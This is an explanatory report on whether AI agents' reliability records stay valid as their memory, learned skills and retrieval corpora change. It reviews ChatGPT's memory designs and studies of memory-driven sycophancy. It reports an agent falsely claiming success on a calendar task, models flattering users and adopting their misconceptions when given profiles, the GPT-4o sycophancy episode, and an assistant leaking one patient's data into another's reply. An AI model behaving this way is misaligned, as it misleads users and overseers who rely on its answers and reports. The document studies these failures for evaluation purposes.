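# Agent memory, learned skills and retrieval corpora: does a measured reliability record still apply after they change?

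## What an agent's version number leaves out

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step, calling tools such as a calendar or a mail client. Developers usually identify an agent by its model, instructions and tools, and they test that combination before anyone relies on it. Many agents also read stored material that keeps changing after the test, including notes about their users, procedures that worked on earlier tasks, and documents that other people maintain. Test results describe the agent with the material it had at the time. Evaluators have not settled whether those results still hold after the material changes.

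*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu et al., 2026) describes an office assistant that handles email, memos, reminders and scheduling for a medical practice. Suppose the practice tests it in January with questions about diabetes medication, and every reply is sound. Over the following months the assistant stores notes about Patient A, who has diabetes and a family history of heart disease. In June Patient B, who also has diabetes, asks about medication options, and the assistant retrieves Patient A's records and copies details from them into its reply. The error occurs because the stored history has grown until the wrong record matches an innocent question. Nobody has attacked the system, and no single memory operation has failed. The model, prompt and tools are unchanged, so the assistant has the same version number in June as it had in January.

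### Fixed components and agent state

In the medical practice, the agent's fixed components stayed the same: its model weights (the numbers set during training), its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), its tools and its program code. These change only when someone releases a new version. The agent state did change. This is stored material that the agent reads while working and that can change between tasks without a release. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, defines state similarly, as anything that outlasts the event that produced it and can affect later reasoning or action.

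Persistent memory is information the system keeps from earlier sessions and supplies to the model in later ones. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives the example of a shopper who mentions a shoe brand in one conversation and gets a suggestion for that brand in another. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a guide for developers, lists user preferences, project conventions and past mistakes among the things worth keeping.

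A learned skill is a procedure, strategy or piece of code that an agent wrote from experience and reuses. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe a developer's assistant that writes a script to check whether a service is working, saves a note on the workflow, and follows the note when the user asks for the same check in a later session. Vendors also use "skill" for instructions that a developer attaches to an agent before release, which are fixed components. A procedure that the agent saves for itself during work is agent state, even if the wording is identical to that of a developer's instructions.

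The retrieval corpus is the collection of documents an agent searches for material to give the model. In a typical case, the corpus includes a company's travel policy, and the agent's answer about hotel limits changes when someone uploads a new policy. Chen and colleagues treat an agent that only searches a static corpus as a related case and focus on agents that write their own state. Who makes a change matters less to whether old test results still apply, because an edit by the personnel department can change an answer just as a note by the agent can.

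An agent searches a corpus through a retrieval index, the data structure that determines which passages come back. It works somewhat like a cookbook's index, where a reader who looks up "aubergine" may miss a recipe listed under "eggplant". Rebuilding the index can therefore change an agent's answers even if the documents stay the same. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) reports experiments in which changing the embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that a search can find similar passages, could alter the evidence that reached the answering model while the memory's content stayed the same.

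### Why frozen weights do not mean frozen behavior

Two formulas describe how state enters an agent's work and how it changes. Al-Tawaha and colleagues supply the response formula:

y ~ π( · | x, r(x, M(t)) )

The input is x, for example Patient B's question. M(t) is the agent state after t sessions, including any index over it. The retrieval step r takes the input and the state and returns the context, which is the stored text given to the model. The model π assigns a probability to every possible response given the input and the context; the dot stands for those possible responses and the vertical bar means "given". The response y is one draw from these probabilities, as the sign ~ indicates. Al-Tawaha and colleagues track the state by ℓ, the number of past interactions; M(t) replaces ℓ here so that the formula connects with the next one. They also run an agent whose r always returns nothing,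 so that any difference between the two agents on the same input comes from stored material.

The update formula comes from Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*:

M(t+1) = U(M(t), H(t))

H(t) is the latest session, and U is the memory system's write function, which may append the session to the store, summarize it, extract facts from it or overwrite older entries. M(t+1) is the state the next session starts from. Zhu and colleagues also include θ for the parameters of U, such as the model and prompts used for summarizing. The short form omits θ because these components stay constant between releases. For a corpus that other people edit, H(t) represents their edits.

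When π, r and U stay constant, U still turns M(t) into M(t+1) over one session. The same question x, asked again, may then retrieve a different context. Given a different context, π assigns different probabilities to the possible responses, even though freezing the weights keeps π itself fixed.

The formulas also imply that a new note changes behavior only on inputs whose retrieved context it changes, so a note about Patient A's treatment should not affect an answer about parking. In systems that give the model the whole memory every time, a new note can affect any answer. H(t) also contains the agent's own replies, which creates a loop in which a mistaken reply in March can come back as a stored fact in April. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) writes out this loop with the agent's action as an explicit input to the update.

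In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested an agent after a calendar service had renamed its participants field from "attendees" to "guests". They gave the same model the same scheduling task and up-to-date tool definition in two runs, and varied only whether it had experience from before the change. Without that experience, the agent wrote "guests" and the event was correct. With it, the agent wrote "attendees", the service ignored the unknown field, and the agent reported success on an event with no participants. Stored material can also improve performance. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights and an external memory reached 2.6 times the single-trial success of a baseline that searched a static corpus.

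### What a reliability record estimates

A reliability record is an agent's measured successes and failures, which people use to judge how far to trust it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an average success rate cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. They measure consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of failures separately. A record can also track a tendency such as sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Changes to an agent's state raise the same problem for all these measures, but the arithmetic is easiest with a plain failure rate.

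The probability that an agent fails a task from its usual mix can depend on the agent's state. If testers run every task on one snapshot, a saved copy of the state at one moment, the share of failures estimates the failure probability for that snapshot. If the agent keeps writing to its memory during the test, the share of failures estimates the average failure probability over all the states it passed through. Users want to know the failure probability for the agent's current state, and they can estimate it from the test record only if that state resembles the ones tested.

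A properly run January test is still valid in June, but applying its results to the agent in June requires an argument. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, separates the validity of evidence from its applicability, and counts evidence toward an agent's permissions only when it is valid and applies to the system's current state. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a related point about tests in which people try to provoke harmful output: the measured harm rate depends on the procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling as well as on the model. For an agent with memory, the rate also depends on the agent's state.

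#### A thousand tasks without a failure

If an agent completes 1,000 tasks without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below about 0.3%. An agent with failure rate p has a (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of completing all 1,000 tasks, and that chance is less than 5% when p is above about 0.3%. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at roughly 3/n after n trials without a failure.

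The rule requires approximately independent trials and future cases from the same distribution as the past ones. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), which applies the rule to conversations with agents, adds that the count starts again when the mix of tasks changes. A change in the agent's state can have the same effect, since the same mix of tasks then runs with different retrieved context. State can also undermine independence, because one bad note may spoil a series of later tasks, and 1,000 tasks run on a single snapshot all share its contents.

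Drug safety researchers use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups, such as an age group, each with its own sample size. Agent states can be treated as subgroups too. If 900 of the 1,000 clean tasks ran on the January state and 100 on the June state, the June tasks alone support an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate, ten times the 0.3% limit for the whole record. Applying the 0.3% limit to the June state assumes that the two states are alike in every way that affects failure.

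#### A failure rate that climbs

Suppose instead that the failure rate rises steadily from 0.1% to 0.5% over 1,000 tasks as the memory fills. The average rate is 0.3%, so the expected number of failures is three, about one in the first 500 tasks and two in the last 500. Few people would see a trend in that. Pooling the results gives a failure rate of about 0.3%, but the next task has a 0.5% chance of failing, which is two-thirds higher. If the rate keeps rising at the same pace, the next 1,000 tasks will produce about seven failures.

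Discarding the old results and testing again helps only if the new test is large. An agent with a constant failure rate of 0.5% completes 100 tasks without a failure about 61% of the time. Kaur calculates that when the true failure rate is 1%, it takes 299 trials to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. At 0.5%, the same calculation gives 598. Testers would have to run all the trials on a snapshot of the agent, because its state would otherwise change again during the test.

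Failure rates in real deployments can drift in this way. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed an agent in production and found that its rate of critical failures rose and then fell gradually, with no single jump. The developers also released new versions during that period, and the rate was 4.7 percentage points higher after one of them, so the case illustrates gradual drift but doesn't establish that changes in agent state caused it. The agent's tasks may also change. To separate these causes, evaluators give the agent the same test inputs, called probes, at several states and compare the results. If the agent does worse at a later state, the operator can consider a rollback, which restores all or part of an earlier state.

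### What "unversioned" means

Microsoft defines an agent version in Foundry, its platform for building agents, as an immutable snapshot of the agent's configuration, and a single edit to the prompt produces a new version. In Anthropic's *Define your agent*, a version covers the model, system prompt, tools, connections to outside tool servers, and attached skills. In the guide's example, adding the sentence "Always write tests" to a coding agent's prompt creates a new version.

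Memory is versioned separately from the agent. Anthropic's developers attach a memory store when a session starts, outside the agent's configuration, and a store can hold 10,000 memories. The agent could fill an empty store without any change to its version number. Each write creates a new version of the memory concerned, with its own identifier. "Unversioned" here means that the release number identifies the agent's fixed components but not its state, even if someone kept a copy of that state.

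In AWS's AgentCore harness, a version fixes which memory resource an agent uses, but not what is stored there. *AgentCore harness versioning and endpoints* lists memory as part of each immutable version, along with the model and the system prompt. In *HarnessAgentCoreMemoryConfiguration*, however, the memory entry holds the address of a memory resource and retrieval settings, such as how many messages to fetch. The stored information can change from day to day, because AWS's memory service extracts information from conversations in the background and merges it with what it already holds.

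A reliability record filed under "version 3" may therefore mix results from many different states, and a user who runs version 3 today may have a state that no tester ever saw. Whether the record still applies depends on what one takes the state to be, and there are three main answers:

- **State is input.** A new memory is like a new email in the inbox, so the system is the same and its record stands as long as the tests covered material of that kind, a view that sits well with the account in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) of memory as something the model has written down and no part of what the model is.
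- **State is configuration.** A changed memory makes a changed agent, as in Shajari's list of changes to the agent itself, where persistent memory and learned skills stand beside the model and the prompt, and someone has to show that the old record applies to it.
- **The record covers changes made under a tested rule.** If testers measured the agent over many sessions while U was updating its state, the record extends to later states that the same U produces under similar use, which fits the view of Zhu and colleagues that reliability belongs to the whole working system over its lifespan.

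## ChatGPT's memory, which is rewritten in the background

ChatGPT keeps information about its users from one conversation to the next. In 2024 this information was a list of notes that the user could read in full. Since April 2025 a background process has also gone through users' past conversations and updated the stored information. OpenAI rebuilt the memory system around that process in June 2026. A subscriber's agent state can now change between two conversations even if the model and settings stay the same.

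Memory affects what ChatGPT does as well as how it words a reply. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* gives the example of a restaurant search, where ChatGPT may add a remembered location or diet to the query. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, an agent for longer tasks arrived in July 2026. In September some subscribers also got "dots", always-on agents that keep working between conversations and carry their memory over from the app to text messages. A mistaken memory can therefore affect a search or a task before the user sees a reply.

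### A list of notes

OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024 and launched it that April, in a form now called saved memories. ChatGPT wrote these notes during a conversation and kept them apart from the transcript. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 post that introduced the current design, explains that the early system depended on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) says that ChatGPT could also pick up details without an explicit request. In one of its examples, a parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a birthday card with a jellyfish in a party hat.

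Users could open the list in their settings and delete any note, but deleting a chat did not delete the notes that came from it. From September 2024, ChatGPT showed a "Memory updated" notice when it changed the list. On some plans, it now ranks the notes by priority.

This is the easiest of OpenAI's designs for anyone keeping a reliability record, because the state is a readable list, it changes while the user is present, and a notice marks the change. But the notes go stale. A note that someone is planning a birthday party for next Saturday is out of date by Sunday, and it stays in the list until the user or a later conversation corrects it.

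### Memories drawn from old conversations

On April 10, 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as saved memories. OpenAI described the addition as insights that ChatGPT gathers from past chats. In a 2026 post, it called the method "dreaming" and explained that a background process synthesizes a memory from many conversations. A fact that comes up naturally can enter this memory without a request to remember it. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. On the same page, OpenAI recommends saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind, because ChatGPT does not retain every detail of past chats.

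Saved notes are separate items that users can read. Information from chat history can change whenever ChatGPT revises its selection of what is most useful to remember. OpenAI suggested that users check this information by asking ChatGPT what it remembered, but the reply is itself a model output, so it can leave things out.

The write function U also began to differ by plan. In June 2025 free users received a lightweight version that drew on recent conversations for short-term continuity, while paying subscribers had a version that reached further back. Test results from one plan would therefore be weak evidence about the other, even when both used the same model.

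In January 2026 OpenAI improved ChatGPT's ability to find specific details in a paying subscriber's old chats, and began showing any chat used in an answer as a source. Those old chats now also serve as a retrieval corpus, which grows with each new chat.

### A continually revised profile

OpenAI began rolling out the current design, Dreaming V3, to paying subscribers in the United States on June 4, 2026, with other countries and free users to follow over the next few weeks. OpenAI says dreaming had never been good enough to be the only memory system, so it had kept saved notes alongside it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the replacement as a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel, instead of the older system's bullet points. OpenAI also cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth and doubled paying subscribers'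 memory capacity.

The background process updates the profile, and ChatGPT determines which details are most important. According to OpenAI, a reply can also draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing guidance that the user writes), files in the user's ChatGPT library and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. ChatGPT looks for relevant material only when it is likely to improve a response.

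In the response formula, M(t) is all this stored material and r is the search for relevant context. If Gmail is a source, other people can change M(t) by emailing the user.

OpenAI gave users a new memory summary page, which it describes as a high-level view of what ChatGPT remembers. The page may leave out details that are less relevant, don't suit a summary, or come from sources it does not display individually. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* notes that the summary complements an earlier feature called memory sources, which lists chats, notes, files or emails that contributed to a particular reply. OpenAI cautions that this list may also be incomplete. V3 users can read a selection from a much larger store than the 2024 saved-memories list, which users could read in full.

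### How a trip to Singapore changes the state

In OpenAI's example of the new process, the memory records that a user is going to Singapore in July. After the trip ends, the background process revises this to "You went to Singapore in July 2026", without the user correcting anything or asking for an update.

Two sample replies to the same question from the same user show why this matters. The user asks for take-out that is still open tonight. With a stale memory, ChatGPT responds as if the user were still in Singapore, where it is just after five on a Sunday morning, and suggests 24-hour restaurants there. With an up-to-date memory, it suggests places near the user's home in Portola Valley, California.

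The update formula in the previous section had the latest session H(t) as its only new input. The Singapore example requires a second one, the date d:

M(t+1) = U(M(t), H(t), d)

Here t counts updates instead of sessions. If the user has said nothing since the last update, H(t) is empty, but the state can still change because d has changed. An evaluator who labels each test result with the number of sessions so far would give the same label to the states before and after the trip. Labeling by date would distinguish them, but only roughly, because an evaluator outside OpenAI cannot see when the process last ran.

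The revision makes ChatGPT more accurate in this example, and most users would want it, but it requires an inference. Suppose the employer cancels the trip and the user never mentions the cancellation in a chat. If the process relied only on the date, it would record a visit that never happened, and later travel advice could build on that error. A saved note from 2024 would also have been wrong in August, but the user could have recognized it as their own old plan.

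### What OpenAI's scores measure

OpenAI compared ChatGPT's memory for paying subscribers in 2024, 2025 and 2026 on how well it carried useful context forward, followed preferences and constraints, and stayed current as time passed. OpenAI published the results as charts, and The Decoder and Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reported figures from them.

| Test | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and first dreaming system | 2026: Dreaming V3 |
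|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Preference adherence | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | not reported | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The recall test uses prompts that require a fact about the user, and a reply earns credit if it uses the relevant context correctly. In OpenAI's example, an underwater photographer asks what to buy so that the flash can set its own exposure. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out what is compatible. With memory, it names a part that fits the user's camera housing and one of their two kinds of flash.

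One check on preferences is whether a vegetarian who asks for meal-prep ideas gets vegetarian ones. The test of whether memory stays current uses prompts whose right answer changes over time, as in the take-out example.

Even with Dreaming V3, about one reply in six failed the recall test, one in four failed to stay current, and slightly more than one in four failed on preferences. The test prompts depend on memory and many ordinary questions do not, so these are not failure rates for everyday use. If each year's memory system also used that year's model, some of the improvement came from the model.

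The scores also average a memory system's performance across many test cases, so they can't show a subscriber whether their own profile contains a serious mistake. They are most useful to someone who thinks a reliability record covers all changes made under a tested rule. On that view, the 2026 results cover a profile that Dreaming V3 rewrote last night.

#### Safety and the quality of advice

None of the three tests measures safety or the quality of the advice. A meal plan can be vegetarian and still be wrong for someone with kidney disease. Following preferences can make advice worse, since a remembered profile can increase sycophancy.

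OpenAI's 2024 and 2026 launch posts report no safety test results, with memory on or off. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that it was taking steps to assess and reduce biases, and was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. The 2026 post reports only on usefulness, freshness and the cost of running the system.

ChatGPT can now access more sensitive material than in 2024. OpenAI has let adults in the United States connect their health records since July 2026. For connections made since mid-September, ChatGPT can by default use the records when relevant without asking each time, although sensitive actions still need permission. A safety test on a new account with an empty memory would not cover any of this. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran the same prompts on their agents with and without memory, and doing the same on a well-used ChatGPT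 account would show how much the stored material affects the results.

OpenAI turns the improved memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in regulated company workspaces. The feature falls outside OpenAI's business associate agreement, the contract under which a US health provider can share patient data with a supplier, and OpenAI tells users not to enter patient data with it. This is a privacy rule, and OpenAI does not present it as a finding about reliability.

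### What users can inspect and correct

A user who spots a mistake in the memory summary can type a correction into a text box, or highlight the passage and correct it there. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a subject but leaves the original chat or file in place.

To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete it from the summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, library files and connected apps, and the changes may not take effect immediately. The "Delete and turn off memory" option clears the information shown in the summary, but if the user later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats.

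These controls edit the current state. Only version history can restore an earlier one, by returning the saved list to how it stood on a previous date. OpenAI lists this feature only among the controls for saved memories, and only on some plans and platforms. A user can also switch from the new system to saved memories where that option is available, but this changes the kind of memory in use and does not restore an old profile.

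Users can also limit what reaches the model. In a project with project-only memory, ChatGPT can use conversations from that project and nothing from outside it. Since August 2026, users have been able to change this setting on existing unshared projects, though the change may take a few hours. Someone who relies on ChatGPT for a recurring job could use such a project to keep unrelated chats from affecting the answers.

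Temporary chats are the most useful control for testing. They used to ignore memory, but since August 27, 2026, users have been able to choose, when starting one, whether it draws on existing memories, custom instructions and plugins. Either way, the chat creates no new memories unless the user saves it. A user can therefore ask the same question several times with personalization and several times without it, and compare the answers, without the test changing ChatGPT's memory. Evaluators use similar probes on a larger scale.

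The comparison has two weaknesses. The setting controls custom instructions and plugins as well as memory, so any of the three could explain a difference. OpenAI also reserves the right to use limited context for safety purposes in rare, high-risk situations, even when personalization is off, so the unpersonalized chat may not be a clean baseline in the situations a safety tester would most want to study.

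### Reconstructing the state behind an old answer

Users cannot recover the full state behind a past answer, even by combining these controls. Suppose someone acts on ChatGPT's advice in June and wants to find out in October what it was based on. The transcript still contains the question and answer, and any sources listed below the answer identify some of the chats, notes and files that contributed. Shared links omit these sources, so a colleague who opens the conversation through one sees only the text.

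The user may be able to restore the saved memories from June. But the background process has probably revised the profile since then, and OpenAI's help page describes no way to retrieve an earlier version. The old chats are probably still there, but ChatGPT can now also draw on four months of newer ones. The contents of a connected mailbox will have changed too.

OpenAI may also have retired the model. It generally keeps a model in ChatGPT for 90 days after releasing its successor, then moves existing conversations to a newer one. When it retired GPT-5.2 on June 12, 2026, conversations that had used it continued on GPT-5.5. By October OpenAI was introducing GPT-6. Repeating the June question in October would therefore test a new model with a new memory state, and a different answer would not show which change caused it.

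A user who expects to need such a record has to make it at the time by saving the answer, its sources, the memory summary, the model's name and the date. Even then, the sources and the summary can leave out material that shaped the answer.

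## User profiles that make models more agreeable

OpenAI's memory tests do not show whether a remembered profile makes ChatGPT's advice too agreeable. Researchers have tested other systems for this by asking a model the same question with and without stored material about the user. Most models agreed more when they had a profile, but the increase ranged from almost nothing to 45 percentage points.

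### Two weeks of real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) draws on conversations with 38 students at US colleges. For two weeks, the students asked their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini, which kept each student's queries in one continuous conversation. They sent an average of 90 queries each, on subjects from household budgets to the health of dairy calves. The average conversation was 34,416 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process).

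The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts. They adapted these from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other users judge who was at fault, choosing only posts whose author was judged to be in the wrong. In one, a traveler with a European visa goes to a hotel during a 17-hour delay and leaves a friend, who has no visa, in the airport. Each scenario ends with a question such as "Was I wrong?"

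The models answered under four conditions:

- **No context:** the model received only the scenario.
- **Raw history:** the model also received a student's whole conversation with the chatbot.
- **Memory profile:** the model received a description of the student's personality, at most 20 sentences long and distilled from the conversation, with an instruction to use those traits in its answer.
- **Synthetic context:** the model received unrelated, machine-written conversations about facts and writing tasks, matched in length to a student's history.

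Jain and colleagues define agreement sycophancy as overly agreeable or flattering responses. GPT-4o labeled each answer as sycophantic only if it did not even suggest that the person asking had done something wrong. On a sample of 300 answers, its labels matched the majority label from three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with synthetic context (points) | Change with raw history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
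|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2 | +11.7 | +45.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −0.6* | +2.1* | +32.7 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −8.8 | +4.9* | +2.8* |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2 | +24.7 | −6.3* |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5.3 | +4.5 | +16.4 |

\* Not statistically significant.

Jain and colleagues report the largest change as "+45%", meaning a rise of 45 percentage points. Their regression codes a sycophantic answer as 1 and any other answer as 0, and the coefficient for Gemini 2.5 Pro with a memory profile is 0.450. Gemini's rate of sycophantic answers therefore rose from 30% to about 75%, whereas a relative increase of 45% would have raised it only to about 44%. Strictly, the coefficient applies to students who were neither men nor liberals, because the regression has separate terms for gender and politics, but those terms were not significant.

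The Llama figures for synthetic context and raw history are the least reliable in the table. Some long contexts made that model produce gibberish, and the researchers excluded 55% of its synthetic contexts and 38% of its raw histories.

### How much comes from context as such

The synthetic conversations contained nothing about the students, yet they raised agreement in three of the five models. For GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini, the increase was close to that from a student's real history. In these models, much of the effect of raw history may therefore come from having a long text before the question, whatever that text contains. Synthetic context made GPT 5.1 less agreeable and left Claude Sonnet 4 about the same.

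The memory profiles were short, so length cannot explain their effect. But the experiment added the profile, which is agent state, together with a fixed instruction to use the student's personality in the answer. No condition combined the instruction with an empty profile or a stranger's, so their effects cannot be separated. Jain and colleagues suggest that instructions to personalize may influence agreement more than the user's context does. Consistent with this, students rated how accurately two of the models described their personality, and those models were not significantly more agreeable when the description was more accurate.

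The information a model had about the user did affect the study's second measure, perspective sycophancy, which is the tendency to excessively mirror the user's viewpoint. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, once with a student's raw history and once without it. The students used a four-point scale to rate how closely each explanation reflected their own politics.

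Adding the history made no significant difference on average. But when the model could infer the student's politics very accurately from it, the ratings were a quarter to half a point higher than when the model could infer nothing. An agent could therefore start to slant its explanations only after a user had mentioned politics often enough, but become more likely to excuse the user's behavior much earlier.

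### The right person's profile and a stranger's

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested the control that the student experiment lacked. They wrote 3,298 probes, each a message from a particular invented person, designed to draw unwarranted agreement. They gave the probes to 14 models under 13 conditions, fixing the context in advance so that only the final reply varied. Without any context, the models agreed inappropriately about 22% of the time on average.

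A one-paragraph profile of the person the probe was written for raised that rate by 6.97 percentage points. A profile of a very different person raised it by 0.35 points, which was not statistically significant. Adding a profile therefore had little effect on average unless the profile fitted the question.

Conversation had a smaller effect, and one less specific to the person. A 32,000-token conversation with the matching person raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 points, and one with a different person raised it by 2.2. When only about a tenth of the text came from such a conversation and the rest was technical, the increase was 2.4 points. Purely technical text of the same length (math, science and coding questions) lowered the rate by 1.45 points.

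That last result differs from the rise that Jain and colleagues saw in three models with synthetic context. Their filler consisted of general facts and writing tasks, and the sets of models also differed. Context alone can change agreement, but the effect depends on the model and the kind of text, so evaluators cannot correct for context length by subtracting a standard amount.

A profile also had more influence when the question came directly after it, as in the first message of a new chat, than when the model read other material in between. It added 3.87 points when that material was the technical text and 1.82 when it was the matching person's own conversation.

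All 14 models agreed more when given a matched profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users were synthetic and their messages were designed to invite agreement, so these figures measure sensitivity to a profile, not how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

### What a memory system keeps from a conversation

Both experiments gave the models a finished profile, but a deployed system first has to decide what to store. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) found that this step can preserve a user's mistake and lose the correction. They tested three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, with five models.

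Their benchmark, MIST, starts with a simulated conversation in which a user insists on a misconception and an assistant corrects it. The model then answers a multiple-choice question on which the misconception would lead it astray. The benchmark has 398 science and medicine questions and 200 moral dilemmas, which the researchers drew from a collection that leaves out controversial norms. They define strict sycophancy as:

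S = P(y = b | y₀ = c)

Here y₀ is the model's answer without context, y is its answer with context, c is the correct answer, and b is the wrong answer that follows from the user's misconception. S is the share of questions that the model gets right without context but answers in line with the misconception once it has the conversation or the memories.

GPT-5.2 switched to the user's mistaken view on 5.7% of the moral questions when it had the full chat history. With memory systems, it switched on 18.1% (Zep), 34.3% (MemOS) and 41.2% (Mem0). Its accuracy on these two-option questions fell from 94.8% without context to 55.7% with Mem0. On the science questions, the switching rate rose from 1.1% with chat history to between 2.6% and 3.7% with the memory systems.

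Memory produced more sycophancy than chat history in 29 of the 30 combinations of model, memory system and subject. The exception was MiniMax 2.5 with MemOS on science questions. On the moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's sycophancy rate rose from 1.6% with chat history to 40.2% with Mem0.

#### Where the correction goes missing

Memory systems often extract short statements from what the user said and leave out the assistant's replies. So when the assistant corrects a user's error, the update step (U in the update formula) can save a note of the error without the correction.

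Bensal and colleagues checked this by changing the assistant's part in the conversation. When the assistant firmly disagreed with the user instead of supporting them, later sycophancy on the moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep but barely changed with Mem0, from 43.7% to 42.1%. When the user accepted the correction, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%, presumably because the user's own statements then included the retraction.

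The prompt around the memories also mattered. When the researchers put the full conversation into the prompt normally used for memories, sycophancy on moral questions was 21.4%, compared with 12.6% under a minimal prompt. A developer who rewrites that prompt, which is a fixed component, could therefore change how agreeable the agent is without changing any stored memory.

#### Three attempts to fix it

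The researchers tried three changes to Mem0 with GPT-5.2. They also tested the system on 1,986 multiple-choice questions about long conversations to check that it could still remember useful things.

| Version of Mem0 | Sycophancy on moral questions | Accuracy on recall questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be opinions or misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
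| Assistant's replies included in extraction | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Conversation summaries in place of extracted memories | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summaries were about as compressed as ordinary memories, so their advantage did not come from giving the model more text. Still, in that set of runs, the same model's sycophancy rate was about twice as high with summaries as with the full chat history (6.1%).

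Neither of the two more effective changes is ready for everyday use. To get the assistant's replies into Mem0, the researchers relabeled them as messages from the user, and the system often stored the misconception and its correction as a single, contradictory user belief. The summaries had no method for reconciling new information with old, which would become a problem as a history grew. Still, the results show that a memory system can reduce sycophancy without forgetting more.

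### OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed chatbot also involved memory, though OpenAI has made only a limited claim about memory's role. On April 25, 2025, two weeks after ChatGPT began using all of a user's past conversations, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous model the next day.

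OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) discusses memory in two places, the first of which is about training. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "may have played a part" in the sycophancy once they were combined. These were changes to the model, which is a fixed component.

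OpenAI had seen user memory make the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but added that "we don't have evidence that it broadly increases it." This suggests that memory contributed to the problem in some conversations, but it doesn't show that memory caused the episode or rule out a broader effect that OpenAI had not measured. Willison (2025), a software developer who had been suspicious of the new memory feature, also took the statement to mean that memory seemed to be part of the problem, though not definitively its cause.

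OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no deployment evaluation tracking sycophancy at the time. Its offline tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The later experiments give stronger evidence that memory can increase sycophancy, but they did not test ChatGPT's memory, so they do not show how much it contributed to the sycophancy in April 2025.

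### When adapting to a user is the right response

People turn memory on because they want answers that fit them. A vegetarian should get vegetarian recipes, and someone who has just lost a job may want a gentler tone. If evaluators counted every such change as sycophancy, a memory system could get a perfect score only by never adapting its answers to the user.

MIST addresses this objection by counting a change only when the model abandons a correct answer, and a user's beliefs do not affect the correct answer to a question such as which base pairs with adenine in DNA. Bhattacharjee and colleagues label each claim for validity before judging the reply, so they do not count agreement with a valid claim as a failure. Their automated grader matched the majority human label on about 92% of 299 examples.

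The student experiment is more open to the objection. Its standard is a Reddit community's verdict, and the researchers shortened the posts and turned romantic partners into friends, which could change who seems to be at fault. One scenario asks whether it is wrong to want some quiet time after work, and many people would say no. Still, the scenario was the same in every condition. A remembered personality might justify different wording or a different suggestion for making up with a friend, but it is a poor reason to change the verdict on what someone did.

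In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models questions with and without a short description of an invented user, and measured tone and judgment separately. The descriptions generally made the models more emotionally validating and more inclined to hedge. When asked for personal advice, the models also became more likely to challenge how the user framed the problem. In debates, they became more open to the user's position. The descriptions had no systematic effect on factual questions.

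Kelley and Riedl also used posts from the same Reddit forum as Jain and colleagues, but on these posts the descriptions did not significantly change whether models held the user responsible. One possible reason the two results differ is that Jain and colleagues instructed the models to use the personality traits, while Kelley and Riedl did not tell them how to use the description. The models and scoring methods also differed, so testing this explanation would require an experiment that varies only the instruction.

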